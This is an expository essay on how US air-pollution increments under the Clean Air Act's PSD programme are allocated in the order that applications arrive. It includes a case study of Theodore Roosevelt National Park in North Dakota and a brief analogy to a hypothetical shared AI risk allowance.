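# First-come, first-served use of air pollution increments, and what it suggests for a shared AI risk allowance

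## How pollution increments work and why the order of applications matters

Prevention of significant deterioration (PSD) is the US permit programme for large new or modified sources of air pollution, such as power plants, refineries and cement works, in areas that meet national air quality standards. Congress added it to the Clean Air Act in 1977. The programme lets pollution in an area rise by a fixed amount, called the increment, above its level when counting began, and each new plant uses up part of that amount. Congress set no rule for dividing the increment among companies that want to build in the same place. Regulators have mostly granted it in the order that companies apply.

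### Why clean areas got limits of their own

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national ambient air quality standards, which are maximum concentrations of common pollutants in outdoor air. Each state then had to write a plan for meeting them. The standards did little to protect places where the air was already far cleaner than required, since industry there could in principle keep building until pollution reached the limit.

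EPA at first held that states had no duty to prevent this. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), brought by the environmental group, a federal district court disagreed. The court reasoned that because the Act's stated purpose was to "protect and enhance" air quality, EPA could approve a state's plan only if the plan protected clean air from degradation. An evenly split Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 1973, as law professor Craig Oren recounts in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration* (2018). EPA wrote regulations to carry out the ruling, and Congress added a modified version of them to the statute in 1977.

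Congress wanted both cleaner air than the standards required and industrial growth. In *Environmental Defense v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, described the aim as protecting the air of national parks and other clean areas "while assuring economic growth consistent with such protection". The increment is a compromise between these two goals. EPA explains in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* that plants may add pollution, but their combined additions must stay under a cap.

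### Baseline, increment and ceiling

The *baseline concentration* is the pollution level from which regulators count, generally the level in the area when the first complete PSD application arrives. The *increment* is the largest rise above the baseline that the rules allow, in micrograms of pollutant per cubic metre of air. The baseline plus the increment gives a *ceiling* for that area. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2005) likens this ceiling to an air quality standard that applies only there.

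Suppose the annual average baseline for sulphur dioxide is 4 micrograms and the increment is 20. The local ceiling is then 24. The national standard also applies, and the lower limit binds. If the baseline is only 10 micrograms below the national standard, pollution can rise by only 10 micrograms, even with an increment of 20.

The size of the increment depends on the class of the area. Congress made the large national parks and wilderness areas that existed in August 1977 *Class I areas*, with the smallest increments, and put nearly all the rest of the country in Class II. A state may move some land into Class III, which has the largest increments, but only if the governor and local governments representing most of the residents approve. The table gives the increments in force in July 2026 under *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.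 PM10 and PM2.5 are airborne particles smaller than 10 and 2.5 micrometres across.

| Pollutant | Averaging time | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 | Annual | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| PM2.5 | 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| PM10 | Annual | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| PM10 | 24 hours | 8 | 30 | 60 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Annual | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |
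| Nitrogen dioxide | Annual | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |

All values are in micrograms per cubic metre. For the 24-hour and 3-hour limits, the rules allow one exceedance a year at any one spot. The gap between Class I and Class II is widest for sulphur dioxide over 3 hours, where the increment in a Class II area is about twenty times that in a national park. A plant well outside a park can therefore stay well within its local increment and still exceed the park's increment downwind.

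According to the second part of *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006), regulators keep a running account of the emissions added since the baseline date and use computer models to estimate how much those emissions raise concentrations. They rarely measure the baseline and add the increment to set a ceiling. The amount left for the next applicant is therefore calculated, and it depends on whose emissions the regulator has already counted.

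### From application to decision

A company needs a PSD permit before it starts building a "major" source. In listed industries, which include large fossil-fuel power plants, pulp mills and refineries, a plant is major if it can emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. In other industries the threshold is 250 tons. Large modifications of existing plants also need a permit. State agencies run the programme in most of the country, and EPA runs it in the rest.

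The applicant must first meet an emission limit based on *best available control technology* (BACT), which the regulator sets case by case after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. Oren notes that under long-standing EPA guidance, the regulator starts from the tightest limit that any comparable plant has achieved, unless the applicant can show that it is infeasible. This requirement is just as strict when some of the increment is still unused.

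The applicant then enters the plant's expected emissions and stack height, the terrain, and weather records into a dispersion model, which estimates how much the plant will add to the pollutant's concentration at points around it. Regulators have often let applicants skip the full analysis if the plant's own contribution falls below a *significant impact level*, a modelled concentration that they treat as too small to count. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) describes this as a screening tool to spare applicants work in trivial cases.

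An applicant above that level must model its plant together with the other sources that have used increment since the baseline date, so the result depends on which plants came first. The legal test is whether the new emissions, "in conjunction with all other applicable emissions increases or reductions", would cause or contribute to a breach of an increment or a national standard. If earlier plants already account for 15 of 20 micrograms at some point, a newcomer that adds 6 there fails, and one that adds 4 passes. The result is the same even if the earlier plants are dirtier, less useful or cheaper to clean up than the newcomer.

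A project that fails the first calculation can still get a permit. Stensvaag reproduces an example that EPA published in 1980, in which a plant able to emit 700 tons of sulphur dioxide a year would breach the increment. The company agrees to run the plant for about 20 hours a day, which cuts emissions to 600 tons a year and avoids the predicted breach. It then gets a permit with 600 tons as a binding limit. Harder options are to use stricter controls than BACT, choose a different site, or obtain an *offset*, which is a cut in emissions at an existing source that makes room for the new one.

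The regulator then issues a preliminary decision and invites public comment. EPA's 1978 rules for state programmes (Federal Register, 1978) required a newspaper notice that included how much increment the plant was expected to use, and gave the regulator a year from the complete application to make a final decision. If the plant would affect a Class I area, the federal officials who manage the land also review the application. In some cases the applicant can then obtain a *variance*, which is permission to build although the plant would exceed a Class I increment.

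### How the first application starts the count

The count begins on the minor source baseline date. The first major source to submit a complete PSD application after a pollutant's trigger date sets this baseline date. The trigger dates are August 7, 1977 for sulphur dioxide and PM10, February 8, 1988 for nitrogen dioxide and October 20, 2011 for PM2.5. The baseline date applies to the clean area where the plant would stand and to any other clean area in the same state where the plant would raise the annual average by at least 1 microgram per cubic metre (0.3 for PM2.5).

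What counts against the increment depends on the kind of source and when it changed:

- A small source that starts up before the baseline date becomes part of the baseline and uses no increment.
- A major source uses increment if its construction began after an earlier cut-off, even if it was running before anyone in the area applied. For sulphur dioxide and PM10 this cut-off is January 6, 1975.
- After the baseline date, every increase at any source counts, and every decrease gives room back.

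Some sources can use up the increment without applying for a PSD permit. Stensvaag lists surface coal mines, small factories, road traffic and domestic wood stoves among them. In 1991 EPA approved a permit programme for small sources in Alaska that let the state license a new small plant even if the plant pushed the area over its increment. EPA relied on the state to repair any such breach later through its overall air quality plan. A large applicant can therefore lose room to thousands of drivers and householders who did not have to show that any was left.

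The first application also affects every later applicant, because from that day on, small-source growth in the area uses up part of the increment available to them. Before that day, the same growth is counted in the baseline and does not reduce the increment.

EPA tried to avoid this arrangement by setting one baseline date, August 7, 1977, for the whole country in its 1978 regulations. The agency feared that going by first applications would create thousands of areas with different starting points, which would overlap as more plants applied. Its lawyers also made a fairness argument. If five small plants were built in one area and five in another at the same time, it seemed odd for only one group to use increment just because a large company had applied sooner in one of the areas.

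Industry groups, Texas and the District of Columbia challenged the single date, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1980). Judge Robinson's opinion rested mainly on the text, since Congress had defined the baseline as the concentration at the time of the first permit application in the area. That choice was deliberate, as the Senate committee had considered and rejected a uniform date and explicitly accepted that some small sources would not be counted. The judge also found the choice practical, because the first applicant has to supply monitoring data where none exist, sometimes for twelve months or more, so the baseline would be based on measurements. A single date would not have produced a single baseline anyway, because air quality on August 7, 1977 differed from place to place.

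The practical argument has held up less well than the textual one. According to Stensvaag, EPA continued to consider the monitoring often unnecessary, and in many cases exemptions and modelling replaced it. Formally, the first applicant must pay for a year of measurements that later applicants can use. When the regulator waives the measurements, the first applicant has the whole increment available at little extra cost.

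### No rule for dividing the increment

The statute contains no rule for dividing the increment among competing applicants. Stensvaag looked for one and found none, but observed that a PSD permit is still valuable because it lets the holder use up part of "a fixed and shrinking resource".

Congress seems to have left states to decide how to use their increments. The legislative history, which EPA summarised in 1996, gives a state broad discretion. The state may consider a plant's size, the share of the increment it would take and the growth desired for the area, and may then refuse the permit or require a smaller plant, even if the plant meets BACT and fits within the increment. In *Alabama Power*, environmental groups asked the court to require EPA both to issue detailed guidelines on how states could use up their increments and to hold some of the increment back as a safety margin. In an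 opinion by Judge Leventhal, the court refused. EPA could offer guidance and insist that states stay within the limits, but each state would decide how to manage growth below them.

Somebody still had to process the applications, and EPA, which ran the programme until states had plans of their own, took them as they came. In the Federal Register of June 19, 1978 it acknowledged that it had been working on a "first-come, first-served basis". It added at once that it doubted whether this method by itself would serve the Act's aims in the long term. States were to specify in their plans how they would allocate the increment, and EPA encouraged them to look at alternatives. It announced studies of three that used economic incentives:

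- Marketable permits would let a plant that cut its emissions below its permitted level sell the difference to another plant.
- Emission fees would charge each plant by the quantity it emitted.
- Emission density zoning would attach a fixed quantity of emissions to each acre, so that a plant would have to buy the "air rights" to enough land to cover what it released.

In a press release, EPA (1978) promised to help states and localities develop efficient ways to allocate their margin for growth. In the meantime, the agency said it would ask state and local officials how each permit would affect an area's prospects for development.

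Another passage in the same issue of the Federal Register shows that EPA understood that delay would leave states with less increment to allocate. The agency was explaining why it would apply the stricter 1977 requirements to most plants without permits by March 1, 1978. It argued that Congress had meant to give states a full opportunity to design their own programmes, and that this opportunity lost value as plants used increment in the meantime. A state cannot auction or reserve increment that earlier plants already hold. First-come, first-served may have begun as a stopgap, but it used up the increment that the permanent rule was supposed to allocate.

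Writing nearly thirty years later, Stensvaag found that almost everywhere no permanent rule had replaced order of arrival as the default, and that states and EPA had often let one source take nearly all of the increment. Some of his examples are existing plants that obtained looser emission limits, which also use increment. In 2001 EPA approved a looser limit for a fibreglass insulation plant that was projected to take 23.5 of the 30 micrograms in the 24-hour PM10 increment. In 1981 it approved a change that was projected to take 87.3 of the 91 micrograms in the 24-hour sulphur dioxide increment.

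Increments may not often prevent later applicants from building. Oren finds virtually no evidence that they hold back growth in clean areas, and he reports, citing an EPA official, that applicants usually overcome the problems increments do cause. He also points out that no state or tribe has ever asked to move an area into Class III, as one would expect if the Class II limits were too tight. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reclassification is politically demanding and a developer may find it easier to redesign the plant or redo the calculation. Still, the order of applications matters only where the increment is scarce, and in much of the country it has not been.

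### What order of arrival does to applicants

When the increment is scarce, the order of arrival can produce two effects. The *incumbency effect* is the advantage a source has over later entrants because it got its permit earlier. The *race effect* is the incentive to apply or build sooner than would otherwise be sensible to secure a share.

In an invented example, three companies, A, B and C, each want to build a plant in the same Class II area, where the annual increment for sulphur dioxide is 20 micrograms. No other source has used any of it. With BACT installed, the plants would add 9, 8 and 7 micrograms at the same point, a total of 24, so for all three to be built, one or more of them must cut 4 micrograms beyond what BACT requires. The cost of such a cut differs from plant to plant.

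| Plant | Adds with BACT (micrograms) | Cost of each further microgram cut | Cost if it applies last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $1 million | $4 million |
| B | 8 | $2 million | $8 million |
| C | 7 | $5 million | $20 million |

If they apply in alphabetical order, A takes 9 micrograms and B takes 8. That leaves 3 for C, which needs 7, so C must spend $20 million to cut the other 4 or give up, although it is the cleanest of the three and A could have made the same cut for $4 million. If A had applied last, it would have paid that $4 million instead. The incumbency effect for C is the $20 million it would have saved by applying earlier.

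An offset would remove the waste but not A's advantage. C could pay A to cut 4 micrograms, at any price between A's cost of $4 million and C's cost of $20 million. The area would get the reduction at the lower cost, but A would be paid for room it received for free.

If C foresees this, it can hurry its application in ahead of B's, even though it does not need its plant for some years. Hurrying costs $6 million, for engineering work done too early and land bought before it is needed, but that is well worth it to avoid a $20 million bill. B is then last and pays $8 million, so the three companies together spend $14 million, less than the $20 million they would have spent without a race. The total falls because C, which has the most expensive cuts, had the most reason to hurry. But if B spends $3 million to keep its place, C is last again and must pay $20 million for its cuts on top of the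 $9 million the two companies spent on hurrying, for a total of $29 million. In every case the air ends at the same 20 micrograms above the baseline, so the money spent on hurrying does not make it any cleaner.

Real incumbents have some advantages that the example leaves out. Sources of any size that were operating before the relevant cut-off dates count toward the baseline and use none of the increment. The Code of Federal Regulations also gives plants that existed on March 1, 1978 an exemption that newcomers do not have. They may expand without showing that the expansion fits within the Class II increment, provided it adds less than 50 tons a year of each regulated pollutant after BACT is applied.

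However, a permit does not fully protect a plant from later cuts. If an area exceeds its increment, the state must revise its plan to bring pollution back down, and the court in *Alabama Power* confirmed that EPA may in suitable cases require existing plants to cut back operations or fit new controls. Industry had argued that Congress intended permit review to be the increment's only protection, which would have left permitted plants much safer. EPA assured the court that it would impose any such measures through a general rule or by reasonably attributing responsibility. Early plants therefore have the greatest advantage while the area stays just below its limit, because they keep their shares and the next applicant must find a way to build with little increment left.

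Developers of advanced AI could face a similar queue under a shared AI risk allowance, a hypothetical limit on the total catastrophic risk that all AI developers may create in a period. If each developer could use whatever remained of the allowance, the early ones might use it all, and every developer would have a reason to hurry.

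## North Dakota, 1977 to 1982: five plants use up a national park's increment

Theodore Roosevelt National Park is in western North Dakota. Until the mid-1970s its air was much as it had been in Roosevelt's lifetime, according to the National Park Service's *Theodore Roosevelt Administrative History*. In 1977 Congress made the park a Class I area. By then companies were planning power plants and fuel plants to use the region's coal, and an oil boom was under way nearby. Five projects already awaiting approval would together have added 7.7 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre over 24 hours, exceeding the Class I increment of 5.

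### Five places in the increment

North Dakota ran its own PSD programme. The state adopted PSD rules in January 1976, and EPA handed it responsibility for enforcement in May 1977, as the National Park Service recounts. That year the State Department of Health used computer models to estimate what each of the five projects would add to the air over the park. It then gave each project a place in the increment in the order in which the applications had arrived. The National Park Service's *Consumption of Class I sulfur dioxide PSD increment, Theodore Roosevelt National Park* lists the results:

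| Order of application | Plant | Owner | Sulphur dioxide added (micrograms per cubic metre) | Share of increment used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coal Creek | UPA/CPA | 1.4 | 28% |
| 2 | Coyote 1 | Montana-Dakota Utilities | 0.7 | 42% |
| 3 | ANG | American Natural Gas | 1.6 | 74% |
| 4 | Antelope Valley 1 | Basin Electric Power Cooperative | 2.0 | 114% |
| 5 | Antelope Valley 2 | Basin Electric Power Cooperative | 2.0 | 154% |

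The original table labels the figures in the fourth column as emissions, but they are in units of concentration. Each figure is the amount the state expected the plant to add to the air over the park.

Coal Creek, Coyote and ANG fitted within the increment and left 1.3 micrograms of it. Each Antelope Valley unit needed 2.0, so neither should have passed the ordinary test.

Both units evidently got permits, because by 1980 Basin Electric was applying to add a third, but the National Park Service does not explain how. The Department of the Interior, which manages the national parks, is unlikely to have certified them, though that would have been the usual way to get a permit once a Class I increment was full. Schneeberg (1982), in *Department of Interior Procedures for Determinations of Adverse Impact*, a memorandum by an EPA attorney, described a case from July 1982 as the first in which Interior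 had cleared plants that would add to a breach of a Class I increment. The state may have exempted the Antelope Valley units as projects already under way when the law changed, or a later calculation may have given lower figures. Neither Schneeberg nor the National Park Service offers evidence for either explanation.

### Two other ways to divide 5 micrograms

The table below uses the same figures to show how much depended on the order of the applications. It compares the actual order with two alternatives. In the first, Basin Electric applies first for both of its units and the others keep their order. In the second, the state ignores the order and scales all five plants down by the same factor, 5/7.7, so that together they exactly fill the increment.

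| Plant | Adds | Running total, actual order | Running total, Antelope Valley first | Allowed if all five are scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal Creek | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.91 |
| Coyote 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 0.45 |
| ANG | 1.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.04 |
| Antelope Valley 1 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.30 |
| Antelope Valley 2 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 1.30 |

All values are in micrograms per cubic metre. Like the state's own running total, they are based on the assumption that the plants' contributions all fall on the same place on the same day.

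If the state refused any plant that did not fit and moved on to the next, then in the actual order it would accept Coal Creek, Coyote and ANG, refuse both Antelope Valley units and leave 1.3 micrograms unused. If Antelope Valley came first, the state would accept both of its units, leaving 1 microgram. It would then refuse Coal Creek, which needs 1.4 micrograms, and accept Coyote, which needs 0.7, leaving too little for ANG. Coal Creek would be refused despite being no dirtier than it was in reality, when it came first and used little more than a quarter of the increment.

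The state would accept exactly three plants in any order. Four plants never fit, because the four smallest contributions add up to 5.7 micrograms, and after any two plants there is room for at least one more. The order of arrival decided which companies could build and how much of the increment went unused. The three plants that fit in reality would have used 3.7 micrograms, while the three that fit with Antelope Valley first would have used 4.7.

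Applicants can also reduce their plants' contributions to fit the remaining increment, and the order of applications then determines which plants must make cuts and which get no increment. In the actual order, the first Antelope Valley unit would have had to cut its contribution by 0.7 micrograms, or 35 percent, and no increment would have remained for the second. If Antelope Valley had come first, Coal Creek would have had to cut 0.4 micrograms, or 29 percent, and no increment would have remained for Coyote and ANG.

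Scaling all five plants down equally would have let every company build, with each giving up 35 percent of its planned contribution. North Dakota could in principle have done this, because all five applications were pending in 1977 and the state did not have to guess who else might apply. But a plant that already had the best available controls might have had to be much smaller to cut a further 35 percent, while another plant might have made the same cut cheaply. A uniform cut does not account for such differences in cost, which auctions and offsets are meant to exploit. It also rewards a company for overstating its planned emissions, since a larger request earns a larger share.

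It also would have left nothing for companies that applied after 1977, because the five plants would have filled the increment exactly. The first five applicants would have benefited from applying early, instead of only the first three.

### Eight more applications

Journalists called the area between the park's North Unit, its South Unit and the Coal Creek plant near Underwood the "Smokestack Triangle". It roughly marked the path pollution would take if the wind blew steadily from Coal Creek to the park. By the end of 1980 the state had eight applications for new projects inside the triangle, and the increment was already full.

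The new applicants could build only if the earlier plants moved or cut their emissions, a new calculation showed more room in the increment, or the applicants obtained variances. The National Park Service thought the earlier plants were very unlikely to move or cut their emissions. The applicants first sought a new calculation, arguing that the models the state had used in 1977 were out of date and supplying newer ones. The state replied that it would allow some development if better models showed that part of the increment was still available.

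The criticism of the models used in 1977 had merit. EPA recommended that kind only for distances up to 50 kilometres, and some of the proposed plants were farther than that from the park. The state had known this, but the law required an early estimate and nobody had yet adequately tested a model for longer distances. By 1980 such models existed. Six companies submitted their own, and after a public hearing the state chose among the submissions to build one method for all six projects. EPA did not approve the method for general use but found it legally defensible.

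The new method had weaknesses too. The state used a single year of weather records, from 1964, taken at Bismarck, well over a hundred miles from the park. It defended the choice by saying that the weather in the two places was generally the same and that 1964 was the last year with hourly readings. One analyst replied that readings from every third hour would be enough, which would have let the state use records from 1971 to 1975. The models also assumed flat ground between a chimney and where its smoke came down, although the park is in rugged badlands.

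Even after the recalculation, the state found that if the companies built all six plants, sulphur dioxide would exceed the 3-hour increment in the North and South Units and far exceed the 24-hour increment in all three parts of the park. Disputes over models continued long afterwards, and the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Relaxes Estimations of Park Pollution* reported a later federal decision to let the state change its method.

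Of the eight projects, six went through the full review. The National Park Service names them:

- Basin Electric's third unit at Antelope Valley, of 500 megawatts
- a 500-megawatt power station planned by Minnesota Power and Light
- Nokota's plant for turning coal into methanol
- Warren Petroleum's expansion of its Little Knife gas processing plant
- a gas processing plant planned by Amoco
- a gas processing plant planned by Phillips Petroleum

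In 1982 the state told five of the companies to seek variances. It excused Phillips because the company's predicted contribution fell below the significant impact level. Basin Electric already held two of the five earlier permits but still had to seek a variance for its third unit.

### How a Class I variance works

Several officials can be involved in a variance, including the *federal land manager*, who is responsible for the protected area. The land manager has to protect the area's *air quality related values*, meaning the things in it that air pollution can harm. *Permit Application Guidance for New Air Pollution Sources* (Christiano and Scruggs, 1985) includes visibility, plants, animals, soils, water and historic sites among them. For Theodore Roosevelt, the land manager was Interior's assistant secretary for fish, wildlife and parks, and the National Park Service's Air and Water Quality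 Division did the technical work.

The increment determines who has to prove what. If a plant would keep within the increment, it can still lose its permit, but only if the land manager demonstrates to the permitting authority that the plant would harm these values. If the plant would exceed the increment, the company must demonstrate that it would not harm them. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out three ways for a company to get a permit in that position:

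1. **Certification by the land manager.** The company shows the land manager that its emissions would have no adverse impact on the area's values. If the land manager agrees and certifies this, the state may authorise the permit.
2. **A variance from the governor.** A company that cannot get the certification may go to the governor, but only over the 24-hour or 3-hour increment for sulphur dioxide. It must show that the increment prevents it from building and, for a national park like this one, that a variance would not harm the area's values. The governor must hold a public hearing and needs the land manager's agreement.
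3. **A variance approved by the president.** If the governor recommends a variance and the land manager disagrees, the president decides and may approve it in the national interest. The National Park Service adds that no court can review that decision.

A plant with a variance must still keep within limits, but these are much higher than the ordinary increment. For sulphur dioxide, in micrograms per cubic metre above the baseline, they are:

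| Limit | Annual | 24 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Class I increment | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| With the land manager's certification | 20 | 91 | 325 |
| With a governor's or president's variance, low terrain | 2 | 36 | 130 |
| With a governor's or president's variance, high terrain | 2 | 62 | 221 |

Under a governor's or president's variance, pollution may exceed the ordinary short-term increments on no more than 18 days a year. The land manager's certification has no such restriction, and its annual and 24-hour limits are the same as those for a Class II area. The 7.7 micrograms that exceeded the increment in 1977 would be less than a tenth of the 91 allowed with a certification. A company's main obstacle is therefore likely to be getting officials to accept its evidence about harm, rather than the quantity of pollution.

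Gathering that evidence takes work. Christiano and Scruggs tell applicants to supply inventories of the area's plants and animals, vegetation maps, lists of endangered species and soil types, and water chemistry data. They also say applicants should examine sensitive species in the field for signs of existing injury.

### The certification of September 1982

On July 12, 1982, Interior announced a preliminary finding that the five plants would have no adverse impact on the park or on Lostwood National Wildlife Refuge, another Class I area in the state. Schneeberg reports that Interior treated an impact as adverse if it reduced the area's national significance, impaired the structure and functioning of its ecosystems, or impaired the quality of a visit. Interior considered how large, frequent and reversible the effects would be.

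The evidence came from the Air and Water Quality Division, which reviewed all six projects, including Phillips. It agreed with the state's modelling and thought that, if anything, the state had overestimated sulphur dioxide. Staff visited the park in early June 1982 to look for damaged plants. They found no sulphur dioxide injury in the lichens, the plants most sensitive to it, and no ozone damage in five other indicator species. They also estimated that the six projects together would shorten the standard visual range by less than 2 percent.

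However, sulphur dioxide in the North Unit had already reached concentrations that had harmed lichens elsewhere. The division could not predict how more airborne particles would affect birds, and it acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" in its conclusions. It strongly implied that existing pollution was enough to cause some ill effects even if the state refused every permit, although nobody had observed any.

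Five of the six applications did not discuss effects on the park's vegetation, animals, soils and waters, and the sixth did so inadequately. By law the companies had to prove that their plants were harmless, but the National Park Service did most of the assessment. The division was stricter about pollution controls, and made Warren Petroleum redo its BACT analysis after finding combinations of equipment that would recover more sulphur.

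Interior's main argument was that existing plants would cause most of the excess over the increment and that the five new plants would add only a little. This fits the wording of the certification rule, which concerns the impact of emissions from the proposed plant. But the increment limits the plants' combined pollution. Under Interior's argument, the more the early plants pollute, the smaller a new plant's share looks and the easier that plant is to approve. Interior limited this problem in 1982 by considering the five plants together. If it had judged them one at a time, each plant's share would have looked even smaller, and the next applicant could have made the same argument.

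### Objections and replies

Environmental groups sent in about fifty pages of criticism. The Environmental Defense Fund said that the National Park Service had made a mathematical error in estimating visibility, and that with the correct, higher coefficients, the new plants would reduce visibility on 17 to 34 days a year rather than the 6 the Park Service had predicted. The National Parks and Conservation Association considered the work on both visibility and vegetation inadequate. A chapter of the Sierra Club, the Dakota Resource Council and the Technical Information Project also submitted objections.

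John Christiano of the National Park Service said of the visibility dispute, "This is not a clear-cut science". He may be right, but that does not settle whether the coefficients were wrong. A range of 17 to 34 days is roughly three to six times the official figure. In its own history of the park, the National Park Service judges that it rebutted some of the criticisms effectively and others less so.

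In late August, new measurements showed a sharp rise in winter sulphur dioxide in the region during the first half of 1982. Interior briefly reopened the comment period. The state thought the rise was temporary and came from flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, at a new oil field. The Air and Water Quality Division issued a supplement with a longer discussion of visibility and saw no reason to change its conclusion. On September 20, Interior published its final determination of no unacceptable adverse impact, which freed the state to grant the variances.

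In 1985, Christiano and Scruggs still called the three tests a working definition and acknowledged that earlier reviews had raised questions about them. Interior was planning at the time to publish an interpretation of the tests. Christiano and Scruggs also warned that pollution could harm a park's values even at levels below the increments. Whether pollution exceeds an increment is therefore a poor measure of damage, and Interior had reason to look at actual effects. The weakness of the 1982 finding was its reliance on sparse data and a disputed estimate of visibility.

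### Gas plants that might have cleaned the air

Phillips, Warren and Amoco wanted to process natural gas from the oil fields around the park. Without such plants, operators flared or vented the gas at individual wells. A study of 235 wells near the park found that they had emitted about 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide in the year to June 1982, an average of about 85 tons per well, which is below the threshold for a major source. The wells did not need PSD permits, but the plants that would have taken their gas did.

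A gas processing plant emits sulphur dioxide, but total emissions around the park could have fallen as operators piped gas from more wells to the plant instead of flaring it. The National Park Service concludes that the variance process could improve the park's air. It gives no measurements from after the plants opened, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A state that strictly applied order of arrival would have refused these plants because the increment was full, and the wells would have gone on flaring. The order in which companies applied in 1977 had nothing to do with whether a later project would add to pollution overall.

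An offset could have dealt with this openly. The gas companies would have shown how much they would cut emissions at the wells and received credit for it. Instead, they went through the same review as two large coal-fired power projects and a methanol plant.

### What late applicants lost

The incumbency effect in North Dakota was mostly delay and extra work. The later companies had applied by the end of 1980 but did not get federal clearance until September 1982. Some of that time went on new modelling that they had asked for. They also faced a federal review of the park's ecology, two rounds of public comment and organised opposition. Meanwhile Coyote, second in the 1977 queue, started operating in 1981, according to the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality's *Department Four-Factor Analyses*.

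The later plants were not shut out, however. Interior certified all five companies that needed a variance, and Phillips did not need one. *A case history of the North Dakota PSD program* (1982), from the National Research Council, takes this kind of flexibility as evidence that PSD can protect clean air while leaving room for industry. That judgement is fair about access but less convincing about protection, because the later plants got in by being allowed to exceed the increment, and the state did not obtain matching cuts from the earlier plants, Coal Creek, Coyote, ANG and Antelope Valley. The burden of making room therefore fell on the park's air and on the newcomers.

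The earlier plants may have been less secure in law than they were in practice. In 2007 EPA proposed to leave plants with a land manager's certification out of later calculations of the Class I increment. The National Tribal Environmental Council and the Forest County Potawatomi Community argued in their *Comments in Opposition to EPA's June 6, 2007 Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that this would be illegal. On their reading, a variance excuses only the plant that receives it, and the state must still bring pollution back within the increment, if necessary through the cuts at existing plants that *Alabama Power* allows. They have an interest in the outcome, since several tribes have Class I areas of their own. If they are right, each variance for a latecomer creates some risk that the earlier plants will have to cut back. Under EPA's proposal the earlier plants would be safer, and the next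 applicant would not have to count the plants with certifications.

There is little sign of a race effect. The five projects were already pending the year Congress made the park a Class I area, and the National Park Service does not report that any of them was rushed. By 1980, companies that applied had no ordinary increment left to race for. A company that expects a variance also has less reason to apply early, because it would gain only an easier and quicker review.

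The outcome might have been different for plants west of the park. The six later projects were all to its east, where they would affect it only occasionally. Prevailing winds would have carried pollution from plants to the west straight over the park, and the National Park Service viewed variances for such plants very differently. In 1983 the Interior Department withdrew two tracts of federal coal close to the park from a planned lease sale and attached air quality conditions to a third. A report written in the park in late 1982 predicted that the first refusal of a certification would almost certainly lead to major litigation.

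## How recounting makes room for later applicants

When an increment was full in North Dakota, applicants could seek a variance or recalculate how much of the increment existing plants were using. The companies that applied in 1980 tried recalculating first, but the new figures were still too high. Two decades later, the state recalculated use for the same park and found that some of the increment was still available. EPA accepted a new method after about five years of argument.

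### Two counts of the same air

The Los Angeles Times reported that by 1999 EPA and North Dakota disagreed about whether sulphur dioxide over Theodore Roosevelt National Park and the Lostwood refuge had risen by more than the Class I increments allow. That March, according to EPA's reply (EPA 1999), the state asked whether modellers should use a plant's highest observed emission rate if the plant had cut its emissions since the baseline date. Much of the later dispute was about modelling choices like this one.

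In May 2003, EPA's *Notice of Availability of Dispersion Modeling Analysis of PSD Class I Increment* reported "numerous violations" of the Class I sulphur dioxide increments, while the North Dakota Department of Health's *Calpuff Analysis of Current PSD Class I Increment Consumption in North Dakota*, published the same month, reported none.

Both sides used Calpuff, a computer model that tracks pollution over hundreds of kilometres, to model baseline and current emissions, but they compared the results differently. EPA subtracted the baseline results from the current ones, hour by hour and point by point, and checked the differences against the increments of 5 micrograms over 24 hours and 25 over 3 hours. The state averaged its predictions for different points in each protected area. It then took the second-highest baseline figure of the year, because the rules allow one exceedance, and added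 the increment to get a ceiling for the whole area. If the second-highest current figure was below the ceiling, the area passed.

Suppose the model gives 3 micrograms for the old sources and 10 for the current ones at one spot in the park's South Unit on one day. EPA would record a rise of 7, which is more than the increment. The state's ceiling for the South Unit was 15.4 with 2000 weather, so the state would not count that day as an exceedance.

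The table shows the state's 24-hour results with the weather of 2000, in micrograms per cubic metre. The last two areas are in Montana.

| Class I area | Baseline | Ceiling | Current | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Roosevelt, South Unit | 10.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 | +2.5 |
| Theodore Roosevelt, North Unit | 25.2 | 30.2 | 12.7 | −12.5 |
| Theodore Roosevelt, Elkhorn Ranch | 25.3 | 30.3 | 16.5 | −8.8 |
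| Lostwood | 13.2 | 18.2 | 12.3 | −0.9 |
| Medicine Lake | 6.7 | 11.7 | 9.1 | +2.4 |
| Fort Peck Reservation | 6.1 | 11.1 | 8.6 | +2.5 |

The state ran the model with six years of weather, and the 24-hour figure did not rise by more than 2.5 micrograms, half the increment, in any area in any year. It found one exceedance in 8 of the 72 combinations of area, year and averaging time. No combination had a second, which would have been a violation. In 1977 the same department had expected five plants alone to add 7.7 micrograms.

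The department had a fair legal argument for its method, because Congress defined the baseline as a concentration and EPA's subtraction never produces one. Stensvaag makes a similar complaint about EPA, and wants regulators to set real ceilings and check them with air monitors. But the state's ceilings came from a model, and the state set each one from the highest readings in the area. Air in the cleaner parts of a park could therefore worsen by much more than 5 micrograms before anyone recorded an exceedance, although Congress wrote the increment as a limit on the increase in pollution.

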